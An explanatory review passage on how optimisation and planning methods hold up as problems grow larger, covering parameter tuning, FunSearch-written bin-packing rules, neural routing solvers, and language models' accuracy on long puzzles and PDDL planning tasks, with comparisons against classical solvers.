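However, bad settings could make the tours much longer. With the best settings, DIMES produced tours of 10,000 cities that were 4.86% longer than the reference tours, compared with 91.31% longer with the worst settings.

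Tuning took six hours at 10,000 cities and 48 hours at 1,000. Each run lasted 100 seconds at both sizes, but the study used 16 tuning instances at the larger size and 128 at the smaller. The truck's solver also has a fixed budget per decision, so engineers can tune it directly on the larger map. Israelsen and colleagues in effect did this on a small scale in their second depth sweep.

Settings tuned at the right size can still do poorly if the instances differ in other ways. In the study, settings tuned on cities scattered uniformly at random were tested on TSPLIB, a standard collection of more realistic layouts. For instances of 500 to 2,000 cities, the tuned settings with GT-Prior gave tours 10.08% longer than the best ones, compared with 3.63% for the default settings. On instances with more than 2,000 cities, the tuned settings did better, at 3.52% compared with 5.51% for the default.

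### When a small sample is enough

An engineer who already has the large instance can make a small one by sampling from it. In *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems*, Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and colleagues (2025) study when an algorithm's performance on such a sample predicts its performance on the whole instance. For each of five algorithms, they prove that a sample of a certain size is enough for the prediction to hold. Three are clustering algorithms, which divide data points into groups, and the other two split a network into two parts with as many connections as possible between them.

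The guarantees vary by algorithm because some results depend on very few points. Single-linkage, one of the three clustering algorithms, starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest points are nearest to each other. Two large groups might have one stray point halfway between them and another far off to the side. When set to produce two clusters, single-linkage would join the large groups through the halfway point and leave the distant point by itself. A random 5% sample omits the halfway point 95% of the time, and single-linkage then usually finds the two large groups, so the sample makes the algorithm look much better than it is on the full data.

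Road networks are harder to sample. If an engineer removes 95% of the intersections at random, hardly any connected roads remain. Testing on a single district keeps the roads connected but shortens the distance to the goal, and the long distance was one of the main reasons the truck needed a deeper search. An engineer therefore can't use these proofs to work out how large a test district would have to be.

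GT-Prior uses a feature that stays nearly the same as the number of cities grows. At all three sizes in *Beyond the Heatmap*, about 94% of the links in the best tours connected a city to one of its five nearest neighbours. When the study applied link frequencies from 500-city instances to 10,000-city instances, tour length hardly changed.

### Rules written by a language model

A configurator adjusts parameters that a programmer has already defined. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, which instead searches for new program code. It prompts a language model with two of the better programs found so far to generate another. A separate program tests the result on training instances and stores it with its score, and the process repeats about a million times. People usually write most of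 the program in advance, so the language model supplies only the rule for the key decision.

One of the test problems was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must immediately put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. According to *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), FunSearch developed one rule on instances like those in a standard set called OR1. The rule beat the best-known hand-written rules on new instances from that set and on three other sets with more items.

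The code helps explain this success. The rule scores each bin by how much space would be left after adding the item, and never uses the total number of items. A longer sequence with the same item sizes and bin capacity therefore requires the same kind of decision, only more often.

Sim and colleagues then tested five rules written by language models and five hand-written ones on 6,064 instances from 12 collections with other item sizes and bin capacities. They ranked the rules by the average number of extra bins. Best-Fit, a simple hand-written rule that chooses the fullest bin with enough room, came first. The FunSearch rule from OR1 came second, but another FunSearch rule with the same training came eighth.

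The first rule probably held up because it becomes simpler when bins are large. Its scores differ only when the remaining space is at most about 20 units. Bins with a capacity of 10,000 usually have far more space left, so nearly all of them get the same score. If the program breaks ties in favour of the earliest bin, the rule acts like First-Fit, a hand-written rule that puts each item into the first bin with enough room.

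Two rules were developed on a different distribution of item sizes, the Weibull distribution. One, from a system called Evolution of Heuristics, was the best of all ten rules on a collection of Weibull instances with a million items each. The other, from FunSearch, had beaten hand-written rules on three Weibull sets with different numbers of items, but it was the worst of the ten on all 12 collections, including the Weibull one. Doing well in a test with more items therefore didn't guarantee doing well even on another set with the same general type of distribution.

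Language models from 2023 and 2024 wrote these rules, and newer models may write better ones. But this kind of search still keeps whatever scores well on its training instances. If those instances all have a bin capacity of 150, a rule that works only at that capacity can score as well as one that works at any capacity.

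## Learned route planners on instances larger than their training

A neural routing solver chooses the next stop using a million or more numerical weights learned from training instances. An engineer can't read those weights to see whether the solver's rule depends on the number of stops, as they could with a bin-packing rule and the number of items. The training instances usually have about 100 stops, while a delivery company may have thousands.

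Most research on these solvers concerns the travelling salesman problem and capacitated vehicle routing, in which vehicles with limited loads serve customers from a depot. Neither problem includes a pursuer or chance events. Size here means the number of stops.

### Building a tour one stop at a time

Many of these solvers build a route by appending stops. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *URS*, describe the usual procedure roughly like this:

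1. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each stop's coordinates and demand into a list of numbers. Layers of attention then mix in information from the other stops.
2. Another part, the decoder, combines the numbers for the current stop with the state of the route, such as the vehicle's remaining load, and computes a score for every stop.
3. The program rules out stops that the route already includes or that the vehicle can't serve.
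4. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities. In use, the solver usually takes the most probable stop.
5. The decoder repeats this from the new stop until none remain.

The network applies the same calculations to every stop, so it can process either 100 or 10,000 stops, but this does not guarantee a good tour.

### Why training stays near 100 stops

Some solvers learn by imitating good tours, which a classical solver has to find first. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, list 1.26 million training instances with solutions at 100 stops, 64,000 at 1,000 and none at 10,000. For vehicle routing with 1,000 stops, finding near-optimal solutions to 64 test instances took 197 hours. At that rate, solving a training set of 100,000 instances would take about 35 years of computing.

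Other solvers learn by reinforcement, trying out tours and strengthening the choices that led to short ones. This requires no solved examples, but memory limits how large the training instances can be. Attention compares every stop with every other, so there are 10,000 pairs at 100 stops and a million at 1,000. In *LRM-1B*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to cut the number of instances per training step from 64 to 20 by the time they reached 200 stops.

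Learned route planners are commonly trained on small instances. Zhou and colleagues compare nine solvers that each handle several routing problems. All nine were trained on instances with 100 stops, and only Zhou and colleagues' own solver was tested on instances with more than 1,000.

### The same models at three sizes

The table gives optimality gaps on the travelling salesman problem, meaning the percentage by which a tour is longer than the best known one. The stops lie uniformly at random in a square. Each learned solver is a single model trained on instances of about 100 stops. Most figures come from *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Davidovitch and colleagues supply the 10,000-stop results for BQ and LEHD, the GenSCO results at the two larger sizes, and the short runs of LKH-3, the current version of the classical solver LKH.

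| Solver | 100 stops | 1,000 stops | 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BQ | 0.35 | 2.29 | 24.00 |
| LEHD | 0.58 | 3.12 | 27.34 |
| INViT | 1.42 | 5.15 | 6.68 |
| L2C-Insert | 0.46 | 4.76 | 7.76 |
| DRHG, 1,000 rounds of repair | 0.0003 | 0.42 | 1.80 |
| GenSCO | 0.0003 | 7.99 | 388.91 |
| LKH-3, short run | – | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nearest neighbour | 24.72 | 25.02 | 23.86 |

Combining the two sources seems safe for BQ and LEHD, because the sources' results for both solvers at 1,000 stops agree to within 0.01 percentage points. The sources use different search settings for GenSCO, but that is unlikely to explain tours almost five times too long.

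Nearest neighbour is a hand-written rule that always goes to the closest unvisited stop. Its routes are equally poor at every size, so building a route one stop at a time doesn't inherently work worse on larger instances. LEHD beats nearest neighbour by 24 points at 100 stops but loses to it at 10,000.

GenSCO also provides a cleaner test of the effect of training size. With the same search settings and the same 1,000-stop instances, the version trained at 500 stops had a gap of 0.25%, compared with 7.99% for the version trained at 100. This suggests that the method can handle 1,000 stops, but that what it learns at 100 stops doesn't carry over to them.

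### Attention spreads over more stops

Attention computes a score $s_i$ for each stop and turns the scores into weights with softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the one relevant stop scores 5 and all the others score 0. With 100 stops, the relevant one gets 60% of the weight. With 1,000 it gets 13%, and with 10,000 only 1.5%, although no score has changed.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay between fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention almost evenly across larger sets.

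The lemma alone doesn't imply worse tours. Flatter probabilities at the last step don't affect a solver that picks the most probable next stop, because the stops keep the same ranking. The damage must happen earlier, when the network uses the weights to average information from many stops and dilutes the information from the relevant one.

In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) test a correction that supports this explanation. They multiply the scores by $\log n / \log n_{\text{train}}$, where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the training size. In the example above, the relevant stop would then keep 64% of the weight at 1,000 stops and 69% at 10,000. The factor equals 1 at the training size, so it changes nothing there and needs no retraining. On vehicle routing, the correction cut the gap by 1.41 percentage points for a model trained on 20 customers and tested on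 100.

The same study found a related problem in the decoder, which summarizes the map as a plain average over all stops. With more stops, that average looks much the same for every instance. Replacing it with a learned weighting helped most when going from 100 customers down to 20, with a gain of about 0.9 points, so scaling up and scaling down may need different fixes.

Davidovitch and colleagues examined the attention weights of a standard network trained on problems with 100 stops. At that size, each stop attended mostly to its close neighbours, but this preference disappeared at 1,000 stops.

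### Stops lie closer together

Test instances usually fill the same unit square whatever their size, so larger instances have stops closer together. With $n$ stops, the average distance from a stop to its nearest neighbour is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 at 100 stops, 0.016 at 1,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* that testing on larger instances therefore changes the distribution as well as the size, even when the same random generator produces the coordinates.

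Magnifying a 1,000-stop map until its stops are as far apart as those on a 100-stop map makes it about 3.2 times as wide, which is wider than any map in the network's training data. Only a small window of the large map can match the training instances in both spacing and width.

An experiment at constant size suggests that spacing matters. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of stops at 100 but gathered them into clusters. The gap of POMO, a widely used solver trained on uniform maps, rose from 0.88% to 3.89%. Clustering also creates long empty stretches between groups, so the closer stops may not account for the whole rise.

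### Early mistakes shape the rest of the tour

A solver that builds a route by appending stops can't undo a choice. If it skips a stop early, it has to return for it later, perhaps from the far side of the map.

Having more opportunities for mistakes doesn't by itself explain a growing gap. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 stops on the same map gives a planner ten times as many choices, but each small local mistake adds only about a third as much distance because the stops are closer together. If mistakes are equally frequent, the total added distance roughly triples. The best tour also becomes about three times as long, so the percentage gap stays the same. The nearest-neighbour rule constantly makes mistakes it can't reverse, yet its gap holds steady at 24–25%. For the gap to grow, mistakes have to become more frequent or leave behind stops that later require detours as long as the map is wide.

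Repairing finished tours gives some indication of how much of the gap might come from mistakes of this kind. Ba and colleagues report results for LEHD with and without 1,000 rounds of reconstruction, in which the same trained network rebuilds randomly chosen stretches of its own tour. At 1,000 stops, reconstruction cut the gap from 3.12% to 0.73% but raised the time for the test set from under two minutes to seven and a half hours. Each round rebuilds only part of the tour, so some of the improvement may come from solving a smaller problem rather than from correcting earlier mistakes.

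In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) describe a more rigid form of early commitment. They trained several solvers on maps with 100 uniformly distributed stops and tested them on maps with 500. POMO moved clockwise around its starting point, while a related solver, AM, moved anticlockwise. Both swung back and forth between the edge and the middle of the map, and on larger maps these swings became more pronounced compared with those of other solvers. Starting POMO from many stops and keeping the shortest tour partly compensates for this.

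In LEHD, by contrast, a simple linear model could predict several later stops from the internal values. When the researchers strengthened the values for stops along an alternative route, LEHD became more likely to choose a next stop on that route, so the information about later stops seems to influence the choice. This may be why LEHD performs better than POMO at 500 stops, though it still performs poorly at 10,000.

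### Local patterns that change with size

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows a more basic difficulty with a simple task, counting the connections in a network. A one-layer graph neural network, which processes each point together with its neighbours, can solve this task at every size. But if the training examples are too uniform, training will, with probability 1, reach a solution that fails on other sizes. The usual preference for small weights doesn't help, because the correct solution generally doesn't have the smallest weights.

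For example, suppose every intersection in the training maps has three roads. The number of roads is then both half the number of road ends and 1.5 times the number of intersections, so either rule fits the training maps perfectly. On a map of 100 intersections with four roads each, the first rule gives 200, which is correct, and the second gives 150.

In routing, what counts as a local pattern depends on how the solver represents nearby stops. Adding stops in a fixed area shrinks the absolute distances between neighbours, but the best tours still link most stops to one of their few nearest neighbours. GT-Prior exploits this regularity. A network that receives each stop's neighbours ranked by distance can learn from a pattern that stays stable as instances grow.

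Davidovitch and colleagues built such neighbour links into their solver, ResizeCO, and its preference for close stops persisted when the problem size increased from 100 stops to 1,000. Removing the links raised the gap at 1,000 stops from 0.81% to 2.42%. For the smaller increase from 500 to 1,000, removing them changed the gap by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Size and layout varied separately

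Li and colleagues tested solvers on 16 kinds of vehicle routing problem, varying both the number of stops and their layout. In this comparison, size mattered far more than layout for RF-TE, a solver trained at 100 stops. Its gap rose from 3.1% to 9.6% when the number of uniformly distributed stops increased from 100 to 300, but was between 3.0% and 3.6% when only the layout changed.

The layouts were fairly mild, though. Each started with uniform stops, some of which were then pushed apart, pulled together, rotated or lined up on a grid. Yi and colleagues used stronger changes, still with 100 stops, and the result reversed for LEHD. On the travelling salesman problem, its gap rose from 0.57% on uniform maps to 5.03% when the stops lay in stripes, a larger increase than when it moved to 1,000 uniform stops. INViT's gap rose by at most 2.1 points on any of the layouts, but it was already larger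 than LEHD's on uniform maps.

Vehicle capacity is another source of confusion. If the average customer orders 5 units, a vehicle that holds 50 can serve about ten customers per trip, and one that holds 250 can serve about fifty. On instances that all had 100 stops, changing the capacity took POMO from slightly better than the classical solver used for comparison to 8.3% worse. Lassoued and colleagues kept capacity constant in their tests because earlier tests of attention scaling had let it grow with the number of customers.

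Practical instances often differ from the training set in both size and layout. Ba and colleagues measured a 20% gap for LEHD on standard library instances with 1,000 to 10,000 stops, compared with 3% on instances with 1,000 uniformly distributed stops.

### Four remedies and what they cost

BQ and LEHD re-encode the remaining problem before every choice, an approach called a heavy decoder. LEHD has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, so most of its computation uses the current state of the tour. Encoding $n$ stops once compares about $n^2$ pairs, but repeating the encoding as the remaining problem shrinks brings the total to about $n^3/3$. Ten times as many stops therefore require about a thousand times as many comparisons, rather than the hundred times needed with a single encoding. LEHD took 2.8 hours to solve 16 instances of 10,000 stops, while LKH-3 found far better tours for them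 in under six minutes. These solvers also typically learn from existing solutions, so obtaining those solutions is again a problem.

Restricting each choice to nearby stops removes most of the growth in the gap. L2R, which does this, had a gap of 4.5% at 1,000 stops and 4.8% at 10,000. It was the only stop-by-stop solver to complete all 338 library instances in the survey. But it was clearly worse than BQ at 1,000 uniformly distributed stops. Ba and colleagues also warn that methods of this kind can produce tours that are good locally but poor overall.

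A solver can also split a large tour into parts of roughly the size it trained on, much as a planner can divide a road network into regions. GLOP does this and produced 16 tours of 10,000 stops in 29 seconds, with a gap of 5.3%. The parts don't include information about the rest of the map, so a bad division limits how good the final tour can be. DRHG avoids a permanent division by repeatedly breaking up a section of a finished tour, treating the intact stretches as single units and reconnecting everything. It had the best 10,000-stop result among the learned solvers in the main table, but took about an hour. On library instances with vehicle capacities and more than 1,000 stops, DRHG did worse than the nearest-neighbour heuristic.

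Training on mixed sizes is the most direct remedy. Li and colleagues trained one model on 31 sizes from 50 to 200 stops and 11 layouts. At 300 uniform stops, its gap was 4.9%, compared with 8.6% to 10.0% for other solvers trained at 100. Their model also had 1.1 billion weights, hundreds of times as many as the others, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the mixture of sizes contributed. The model needed six graphics processors for training instead of one, and took about four times as long per instance.

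### Adapting to the target size without solutions

ResizeCO is a diffusion solver, which learns by filling in missing parts of good solutions. It first trains on small instances with known solutions, learning to predict hidden links in 100-stop tours, and then continues training at the size where it will be used.

The second stage trains on large instances without solutions, which works because it compares the solver's tours with each other rather than with the best tour. For each instance, the solver draws a group of 8 to 64 tours, shortens them with a quick local search and compares their lengths with the group average. If four tours have lengths of 23.2, 23.4, 23.6 and 23.8, the average is 23.5, so training makes the choices behind the first two more likely and those behind the last two less likely.

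The network produces a tour in a single pass, and a search on the graphics processor then improves it by exchanging up to five links at a time. On the travelling salesman problem, the resulting tours had gaps of 0.33% at 500 stops, 0.81% at 1,000 and 4.03% at 10,000. MaskCO, the diffusion solver that ResizeCO builds on, had gaps of 3.99%, 8.10% and 362% at those sizes without adaptation.

Leaving out one component at a time shows where the improvement at 1,000 stops comes from.

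| Version of ResizeCO | Gap at 1,000 stops |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.81% |
| Without the improved local search | 1.29% |
| Without neighbour links in the encoder | 2.42% |
| Without initial training on small instances | 2.67% |
| Without training at the target size | 3.23% |

Training at the target size matters most, but ResizeCO did much better than MaskCO even without it. Training on small instances first also helps, since a model that started at 1,000 stops did worse than one that had first trained at 100.

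Adapting a model to a larger size takes a long training run, and the engineer has to know that size in advance. Going from 100 to 1,000 stops took 200,000 training steps, with 24 instances per step and eight tours per instance, for a total of about 38 million tours. The model had to be adapted to 1,000 stops before it could be adapted to 10,000. A company whose daily number of deliveries varies can instead train one model on mixed sizes in a single run. One such model had gaps of 0.36%, 0.97% and 4.27% at the three sizes, only slightly worse than three separate models, one for each size. Its training included all three sizes, so these results don't show how well it would do on others.

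### Learned and classical solvers at equal running time

Davidovitch and colleagues also compared ResizeCO with LKH-3 and HGS, a leading classical solver for vehicle routing. For each result in the table, ResizeCO learned from solved instances of the next smaller size, such as 500 for a test at 1,000, and then adapted to the test size. Times are for the whole test set.

| Problem | Classical solver | ResizeCO |
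|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 500 stops | 0.12% in 9 s | 0.18% in 12 s |
| Travelling salesman, 1,000 stops | 0.14% in 23 s | 0.11% in 17 s |
| Travelling salesman, 10,000 stops | 0.09% in 5.6 min | 1.83% in 4.6 min |
| Vehicle routing, 500 stops | 2.96% in 52 s | 2.71% in 28 s |
| Vehicle routing, 1,000 stops | 2.44% in 2.4 min | 2.32% in 1.2 min |
| Vehicle routing, 10,000 stops | 0.85% in 2.2 h | −0.15% in 2.2 h |

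The negative gap means ResizeCO's routes were shorter than those HGS found in four hours per instance. This is an advance for learned solvers, which had been far behind at this size.

However, the time limits were very short, with HGS given less than half a second for each 500-stop instance. On the travelling salesman problem with 1,000 stops, LKH-3 was ahead again after about a minute in total for all 128 instances, with 0.04% against 0.10%. The times are also not directly comparable, because ResizeCO ran on a data-centre graphics processor and the classical solvers ran on one core of an ordinary processor. Dividing the instances among eight cores would make the classical times much shorter.

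HGS is also a weak baseline on very large instances. In the survey, HGS had an average gap of 7.9% on six library instances with more than 10,000 stops, while AILS-II, another classical solver, had a gap of 1.6% with the same time limit. Davidovitch and colleagues didn't test AILS-II, so their results don't show whether ResizeCO is the best solver at 10,000 stops or only better than HGS.

With more time, the classical solvers clearly find better routes. For travelling salesman instances with 1,000 to 10,000 stops, Ba and colleagues report an average gap of 0.01% for LKH-3 after about ten minutes, and 1.46% for DRHG, the best learned solver they tested, after 48 minutes. At the end of 2026, a learned solver is a sensible choice for a dispatcher who needs a good route within seconds, has a graphics processor and knows roughly how many stops to expect. A classical solver is normally the better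 choice for someone who can wait a few minutes.

### Straight lines instead of roads

None of these size comparisons uses real road distances. Even the survey's library instances, some of which come from maps of actual countries, use straight-line distances.

*SPACE* (2026) notes that urban deliveries are often asymmetric, meaning that the distance between two stops can depend on the direction of travel, while most neural solvers rely on coordinates and assume equal distances in both directions. It reports that the solver by Zhou and colleagues had a gap of 6.1% on symmetric vehicle routing with delivery time windows and 11.3% on the asymmetric version.

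Road distances could also weaken the remedies that work best on large instances. Two stops on opposite banks of a river may be 200 metres apart on the map but five kilometres apart by road. A solver that limits its choices to the nearest stops in a straight line would include stops on the far bank and might leave out the ones closest by road.

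## Language models planning longer problems

A general-purpose language model needs no special training for routing, unlike the neural routing solvers. It reads a description of the problem and writes a plan one step at a time, so a longer plan gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the plan. A plan of $t$ steps is then correct with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time. The success rate falls to 50% at a length of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

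The effect is large in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
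| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time seems to lose the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi somewhere between six and nine disks, although its accuracy per move stays the same. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found similarly abrupt drops on nine kinds of puzzle, with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop is a sign of pattern matching. But a small constant error rate also produces an abrupt drop when the number of moves grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

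The formula is too pessimistic if the model can repair its mistakes. A truck that takes a wrong turn can often go back and lose only a few steps. A model can also attempt each step three times and take the majority answer, which cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03% and raises success over 100 steps to 97%. This works only if the attempts don't share mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, just over a million moves. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and no repair, a solution that long would contain about a thousand mistakes.

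### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started an argument about what such failures mean. The researchers, at Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They made four puzzles larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people while keeping the rules the same.

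Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise to larger puzzles.

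Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised several objections:

- **Output limits.** A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the test counted every such case as a failure.
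- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate. Lawsen acknowledges that the number of trials was small.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised Apple paper leaves out river crossings with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusion because the failures began at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. In the river crossing, models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

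An early first error rules out a lack of space, but compounding errors would also produce one. If 2.5% of moves are wrong, the first error comes at move 40 on average, however long the full solution is. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the size of the puzzle from the number of moves requested by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking for the first few moves, then for more and more. It also relabels the disks at random so that a memorised solution is no use. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. This supports the explanation that models slip while carrying out the moves, at least for the Tower of Hanoi.

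Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain why models fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

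The river-crossing results changed once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because a boat for four can repeatedly carry two pairs across and bring one back, with every actor always beside their own agent. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but they all follow this routine. A boat for three doesn't allow it, so the smaller puzzles require more planning.

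A solver may fail at a large size because of a flaw in the test. Before blaming the solver, an evaluator has to check that the instance has a solution, that the answer fits within the allowed length, and that increasing the chosen measure of size makes the problem harder.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Lawsen's short program is about the same length for 5 disks as for 15. It shows that a model can produce the method, but not that the model can carry out the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks without a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied execution separately by giving models the plan and all the necessary knowledge.

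The model had to keep a running total. It received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to the total. The model did not have to choose its actions, so a wrong total could only come from mistakes in carrying out the plan.

Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first step. But after 15 turns, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent.

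To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. For models affected this way, $p^t$ is too optimistic if $p$ is the accuracy of the first step. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

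Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini about one in 540. The difference would hardly show in a test of ten additions, where both models would get at least 98% of the totals right.

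Adding numbers is much easier than steering a truck along a route, because the order of the additions doesn't matter, whereas the correct turn at an intersection depends on where the earlier turns have led. A model that fails at long sums is therefore unlikely to carry out a long route reliably, but a model that succeeds at them may still fail at long routes.

### Frontier models and classical planners

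Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested both abilities together. They generated 360 new tasks, covering eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received each task in PDDL, a formal language for describing objects, actions and goals. They had one attempt per task and no tools. A separate program checked every plan.

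The updated results cover 45 tasks of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks in total, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

| Task | Largest instances | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved by the best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 477 blocks | 34 | 29 |
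| Serving sandwiches | 284 children | 44 | 31 |
| Painting a floor | 899 tiles | 25 | 21 |
| Running an elevator | 470 passengers | 36 | 45 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 16 | 34 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 78 boxes | 15 | 22 |
| Collecting spanners | 474 spanners | 45 | 38 |
| Delivering packages | 49 vehicles | 30 | 33 |

The number of objects predicts difficulty poorly here. Gemini solved every spanner task, with up to 474 spanners, but only about a third of the rover tasks, which had at most 29 rovers. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a task repeats the same pattern of actions, as in the river crossing with a boat for four.

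Familiar words also help the language models. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231, but GPT-5's fell to 152. Names don't affect the classical planners, which also use far less computing power and often solve a task within seconds on a single processor core. They still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest possible plan.

### Results by size in 2026

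Most of the detailed results by size come from Blocksworld. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles that required digging blocks out of separate towers and stacking them in a given order. The model found some shortest possible plans even with more than 100 blocks to retrieve, then began to fail intermittently. Across the whole range, up to 220 blocks, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were the shortest possible. The paper's description of "near-perfect precision" therefore fits the best runs better than the full set.

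The model used about 47 more reasoning tokens for each additional step in the plan. At that rate, a plan of about 1,400 steps would use 65,536 reasoning tokens, the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached on some tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The problem's structure also affected plan quality. When two of the required blocks started in each tower, the share of valid plans stayed the same, but only 10% of plans were the shortest possible.

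Classical planners stalled at about 25 blocks in the same study, but they had only 60 seconds per problem. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) used 48 Blocksworld problems chosen to strain classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while two classical planners solved 13 and 22 within 300 seconds. These results show that general search struggles on large instances under a short time limit. They don't show that Blocksworld needs a language model, because a simple program can solve it at any size by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the same strategy.

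Smaller models fail on much smaller problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) described Blocksworld problems in ordinary language and asked three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, for a plan. At 30 blocks, none solved more than 20% of the problems. The larger Gemini models had received formal descriptions, so the difference could come from the model, the wording or both.

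The newest models can make complete plans without tools and still take unnecessary steps. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked models for the shortest solutions to sliding-block puzzles. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all scored 100% for execution and coordination, so a test that counted only completed puzzles would rank them equally, but their average gaps from the shortest solution were 8, 10 and 13 moves. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86% for coordination, with an average gap of 31 moves.

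Letting a model act step by step doesn't necessarily help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that models succeeded less often in every kind of task when they acted one step at a time than when they planned everything in advance. Difficulty didn't follow plan length in these tests either.

### Letting a solver do the search

A model can avoid writing a long plan by describing the problem formally and having a classical planner solve it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, this method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 100% at every size up to 100 blocks.

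However, that score measures translation. The classical planner ran out of time as the problems grew, so the researchers compared the model's files with correct ones and counted a match as a solved problem. A problem could therefore count as solved even if the planner would time out and leave the user without a plan.

Writing the file can also become too much work, because the formal file must list every child even when the original description just says "There are 1,000 children, numbered 1 to 1,000." On a sandwich-serving task with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of the files right, but with 1,000 it couldn't complete them. The researchers instead had the model write a short program that generates the file. As the number of children grows, the program stays about the same length, and this approach generally scaled best. The classical planner still has to solve the generated problem.

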